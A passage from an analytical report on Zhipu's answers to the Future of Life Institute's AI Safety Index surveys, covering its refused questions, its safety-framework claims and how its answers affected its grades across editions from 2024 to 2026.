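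Zhipu also said that its crawlers respect robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell crawlers to stay away. TC260's standard forbids using web pages whose owners have refused collection this way. Zhipu's answer on copyright is much harder to believe. FLI asked whether the company trains on copyrighted works "without consent, compensation, or attribution", and Zhipu said no, while xAI said yes. Most web pages are under copyright, and Zhipu trained GLM-4 on a huge collection of text that included web pages. It is hard to see how it could have obtained the owners' consent. Zhipu may have understood the question as asking whether it broke the law.

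### What Zhipu refused to answer or left blank

Zhipu wrote "Not convenient to disclose" in answer to eight questions. Two were about testing, during training and after release. In the other six, FLI had asked:

- what powers the board has besides appointing a chief executive, such as a veto over releases
- how board members stay informed about the company
- whether the company can put safety before profit, and what protects such a decision from shareholders
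- at what level of risk or capability it would stop publishing a model's weights
- at what level it would restrict fine-tuning
- at what level it would check customers' identities before giving them access.

A company can state a threshold for publishing weights without revealing trade secrets. xAI answered all three threshold questions in a single line, naming the abilities of an expert virologist and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The question also had practical importance for Zhipu, which was already publishing weights and can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

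In December 2024, shortly after FLI stopped collecting evidence, Zhipu and 16 other companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories promised to define baselines for safety risks, take appropriate safety measures when releasing open-source models, and proactively disclose how they govern safety, which are much the same things Zhipu had just declined to tell FLI about.

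The survey's last part, on existential safety, is almost empty. Zhipu ticked the option saying it aims to build AI that can do most human intellectual tasks. Neither Zhipu nor xAI gave a definition of safety or alignment for such AI, a plan for aligning superintelligent AI, a way to stop attackers from misusing open-source models, or a probability of catastrophe at which it would pause development. A few other questions have one answer each, probably from xAI.

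These gaps may exist because whoever filled in the form stopped after question 75, not because Zhipu deliberately refused to answer. Zhipu wrote something, usually just "NO", in the comment box at the end of each of the first six parts, but left the last box empty. Zhipu's leaders did know about the subject. According to FLI's grading sheet, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed a statement in 2024 that AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", and had given a speech on the need for research into aligning superintelligent systems.

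## How did the answers affect Zhipu's grades, then and later?

Zhipu came fourth of the six companies in December 2024, with a D overall. The table shows its grades from the Future of Life Institute and the number of indicators for which the institute cited Zhipu's survey answers on the grading sheets.

| Domain | Grade | Score | Indicators | Indicators citing Zhipu's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
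| Risk Assessment | D+ | 1.55 | 6 | 4 |
| Current Harms | D+ | 1.50 | 9 | 4 |
| Safety Frameworks | F | 0.35 | 8 | 0 |
| Existential Safety Strategy | F | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Governance & Accountability | D | 1.18 | 10 | 3 |
| Transparency & Communication | C | 2.17 | 5 | 1 |
| **Overall** | **D** | **1.11** | **42** | **13** |

Zhipu avoided a deduction from its grades just by replying to the survey, and its answers gave the reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have had.

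### The deduction for not replying

FLI itself lowered the Transparency score of every company that did not engage with the questions, and it told the reviewers to ignore participation when they graded that domain.

In its main text, FLI called the deduction "one grade step", which could mean the step from a B to a B-, or about a third of a point. On the grading sheet, it called the deduction "one grade point", which is the distance from a B to a C. FLI also considered a small bonus for Zhipu and xAI, which it called "⅓ grade step" in one place and "1/3 extra point" in another. So it seems to have used "step" and "point" to mean the same thing, which would make the deduction a full point.

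FLI said that dropping the bonus didn't change the ranking, which doesn't fit this reading. An extra third of a point overall would have raised Zhipu from 1.11 to 1.44, above OpenAI's 1.32. FLI's remark would be true if a step were only a third of a point, because the bonus would then have added about 0.11 overall. But "one grade point" is FLI's plainest wording, so the calculations below use it.

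Zhipu's six scores add up to 6.75 and average 1.125, slightly more than the 1.11 FLI printed. If Zhipu had not replied, its Transparency score would have been 1.17, its total 5.75 and its average about 0.96. FLI rounds down when it converts scores to letters (OpenAI's 0.93 for existential safety became a D-), so Zhipu would have received a D- overall instead of a D. It would still have finished ahead of xAI, at 0.75. With the smaller deduction, Zhipu would have averaged 1.07 and kept its D.

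The deduction made much more difference to how Zhipu compared with other companies on Transparency.

| Company | Replied | Transparency score | Score without the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| Zhipu | Yes | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Anthropic | No | 1.63 | 2.63 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 1.13 | 2.13 |
| OpenAI | No | 0.88 | 1.88 |
| Meta | No | 0 | 1.00 at most |

Without the deduction, Anthropic would have come first and Zhipu's lead over Google DeepMind would have shrunk from 1.04 points to 0.04. So most of Zhipu's lead in its best domain came from replying to the survey. The reviewers' comments are consistent with this, since they praised Anthropic's risk communication and didn't mention Zhipu in this domain.

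Zhipu would have come fourth overall whether or not the others had points deducted. But a full-point deduction would have put xAI last, with 0.58 overall to Meta's 0.65.

### What the answers were worth

FLI did not publish the reviewers' reasons row by row, so nobody can calculate how much Zhipu gained from its answers. Comparing Zhipu with xAI and Meta gives some idea of the gain in Risk Assessment, the domain that relied most heavily on the survey.

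xAI replied too, but mostly with "No". It said that it did no pre-training risk assessments, ran no Delphi processes and had consulted no experts in any of the six areas FLI listed. It did name two outside testers, Surge and Scale, and FLI put them on the grading sheet. xAI still scored 0, which means that every reviewer who graded it gave it an F. If naming outside testers earned xAI nothing, Zhipu probably owed its 1.55 mainly to its other entries: the capability forecasts, the Delphi process, and the two overly generous "Yes" entries for testing cyberattack and persuasion skills.

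Meta didn't reply to the survey and scored 1.50 on its published work. In one experiment, 62 Meta employees attempted a hacking challenge, first with only the internet and then with Meta's AI as well. In another, pairs spent six hours planning a chemical or biological attack, some with the AI and some without, and experts judged the plans. Zhipu had published nothing comparable but scored 0.05 more. One reviewer choosing a D+ over a D could account for that gap, so the two companies effectively tied.

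This looks too kind to Zhipu. The reviewers had reasons to mark Meta down. It had not tested for autonomy, scheming or persuasion, and FLI noted that Meta's descriptions of its experiments did not mention removing the model's safeguards. That omission matters for a company that publishes its model's weights. But Zhipu also published weights, and it gave the reviewers no experiments to assess.

As an extreme case, suppose Zhipu had not answered the survey, had lost the point in Transparency, and had received a 0 for Risk Assessment, as xAI did. Its average would have been 0.70, just below xAI's. The answers probably had a smaller effect on these two domains, because the reviewers could still have given some credit for the GLM-4 paper.

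The effect of Zhipu's answers is visible in the reviewers' comments on the Current Harms domain. Zhipu had the lowest score of the six companies on TrustLLM, a set of tests covering truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy (0.696, while the others scored between 0.721 and 0.757), and no results on the three other benchmarks FLI used. Yet it finished above Meta and xAI in this domain. The reviewers criticised companies for training on users' conversations and named only Anthropic and Zhipu as having default settings that prevent it. Zhipu's credit for this came entirely from the survey. The reviewers were less impressed by its watermarks, which it did not seem to document publicly.

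Zhipu's answers about governance could have helped or hurt it. FLI recorded the risk committee, the board's crisis training and the anonymous reporting channel for staff, but also the lack of independent directors. The reviewers acknowledged that Zhipu shares risk data with the authorities, which it had also reported in the survey, but still judged its governance limited in scope and transparency.

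### Why Zhipu received two Fs

All six companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for unacceptable risk, stronger safeguards for higher levels of risk, and conditions for pausing development if the company could not manage the risk. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in 2025.

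When FLI stopped collecting evidence, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks. Zhipu, xAI and Meta each scored 0.35. They had not yet missed the deadline for publishing theirs, and FLI's grading scale allowed a D for a framework still in development, but most reviewers evidently graded more strictly. Zhipu had given them little reason to be lenient. It had refused to say at what level of risk it would stop publishing weights, and had answered "NO" when asked about a public threshold for pausing development.

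Better answers might not have helped, though. xAI told FLI that it was writing a framework and named two capability thresholds it had already set. FLI passed this on to the reviewers in a footnote, and xAI got the same score as Zhipu.

Every reviewer who graded Zhipu on Existential Safety Strategy gave it an F. Zhipu left Question 74 of the survey blank, although companies were warned there that the panel would grade their plan on the information they provided in response. The grading sheet listed no published strategy from Zhipu and only one English paper on technical safety, about training a model on people's ratings of its answers. xAI linked to a blog post and got 0.35, which is also an F. A similar link would have added only about 0.06 to Zhipu's overall score.

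### Zhipu's answers in 2025

The Future of Life Institute sent out a shorter survey of 34 questions on 28 May 2025. It listed responses from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu, and none from the other four companies it was grading. It also published the three companies' answers on safety practices. In several of them, Zhipu claimed more than it had in 2024.

| Subject | Zhipu in 2024 | Zhipu in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
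| Safety framework | No public threshold for pausing development | Published, with implementation in progress |
| Biological and chemical weapons | No consultation with top-level experts | Fine-tuning tests before release |
| Plan for keeping human-level AI safe | Blank | Exists internally but unpublished |
| Safety teams | 50 people, 48 of them in content security | Confidential |
| Telling the authorities about risk | Shares assessments before release | Written policy to notify a regulator if a model exceeds the acceptable risk |

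Zhipu's most impressive claim is that it had run fine-tuning tests in five areas: biological, chemical, cyber-offence, persuasion and "political". The developer trains a model to be good at a dangerous task, then measures how good it has become. These tests are especially relevant to a company that publishes its models' weights. OpenAI and xAI said they had done no such tests. OpenAI said it had instead tested versions of its models trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, which it considered appropriate because it did not release the weights.

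If Zhipu's answer was accurate, the company had done something that OpenAI had not, and its tests had covered biological and chemical weapons, on which it had consulted no top-level experts a year earlier. But Zhipu gave no results or methods, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not count the tests as dangerous capability evaluations. In the July 2025 edition of the index, FLI wrote "None" for Zhipu under biological and chemical risks and under cyber-offence. It based that table on model cards, which developers publish to describe a model and its tests. FLI still listed GLM-4, for which it had entered "Yes" under cyberattacks seven months earlier. So the entry changed because FLI wanted published evidence, not because anyone had learned something new about GLM-4.

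Zhipu's answer about the framework is the easiest to check, because a published document should be possible to find. FLI didn't find one, gave Zhipu 0 for Safety Frameworks, and advised it to publish the framework it had promised in Seoul. The survey offered the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)", but Zhipu didn't choose it. Zhipu may have had in mind a Chinese document or the industry commitments it had signed in December 2024, and FLI acknowledges that language barriers may affect its research. But in July 2026 FLI still reported that Zhipu had no published framework, so the answer was probably wrong by FLI's definition.

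Zhipu said it preferred not to release its plan for human-level AI because its models had not reached that level. This is a weak reason, since outside experts can help most with a plan before the company needs it. The reviewers gave Zhipu another 0 for existential safety.

Its answers about emergencies were more detailed. Zhipu said it could roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported having a written emergency plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It did not tick the option for a full live drill.

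### Later editions of the index

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Overall grade | Score | Did Zhipu answer the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | D | 1.11 | Yes |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | 33 | F | 0.62 | Yes |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 35 | D | 1.12 | Probably |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 37 | D- | 0.88 | Yes |

The winter 2025 edition came out in December 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered that edition's survey. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai in the index, was probably one of them, since it replied in all the other rounds. In the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute named Z.ai among the five companies that answered. The other four, including xAI, did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). If Z.ai did reply in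 winter 2025, it is the only company to have answered all four surveys.

The four scores are not a reliable record of how Zhipu's safety practices changed, because FLI changed its grading between editions. Between the first two, for example, it dropped the automatic deduction and made participation in the survey one indicator among 33. It also removed the indicators for pre-training risk assessments and for access after release, two of the four Risk Assessment indicators for which it had relied on Zhipu's answers. Zhipu's score in that domain fell from 1.55 to 0.35.

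The change in Current Harms follows a similar pattern. In July 2025 the reviewers named Anthropic as the only company that did not train on users' conversations by default, although the 2024 panel had given Zhipu the same credit. The new survey had no section on user data, so Zhipu may have lost the credit only because FLI had stopped asking about it. The panel had also changed. Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh did not take part, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT joined for the first time.

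The last two editions are easier to compare, because FLI kept all 35 indicators from winter 2025 and added only two. Z.ai's score fell from 1.12 to 0.88. The new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, probably don't explain the fall, because both belong to Current Harms, where Z.ai received its best grade, a C-.

Z.ai's other grades in summer 2026 were a D for Information Sharing, a D- for Safety Frameworks, and Fs for Risk Assessment, Existential Safety and Governance & Accountability. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) called it more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents. But FLI found no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, although the company had reported an anonymous channel in 2024. FLI advised Z.ai to publish its whistleblower policy and a full safety framework.

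### Are the grades fair to a Chinese company?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has acknowledged that its method may put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. In the July 2025 edition, FLI called its approach "rather Western-centric" because it rewards companies for governing themselves and sharing information, practices that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulates generative AI, so companies there have less reason to write their own rules. Some indicators fit Chinese companies badly, such as whether a company has reported on its safety practices through a process run by the G7, which China doesn't belong to.

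This is a good reason not to treat a low grade as proof of weak safety practices. A company that reports everything to its regulator but publishes nothing could be fairly safe and still do badly in the index. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. FLI noted that a February 2024 version of China's security requirements for generative AI mentioned them, but the draft national standard current in mid-2025 did not.

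The caveat also does not excuse the missing framework, because Zhipu had promised in Seoul to publish one. Chinese regulation has also helped the company. Z.ai received a D- for Safety Frameworks in 2026 without having published a framework, and FLI said the company's rating largely reflected China's regulatory environment.
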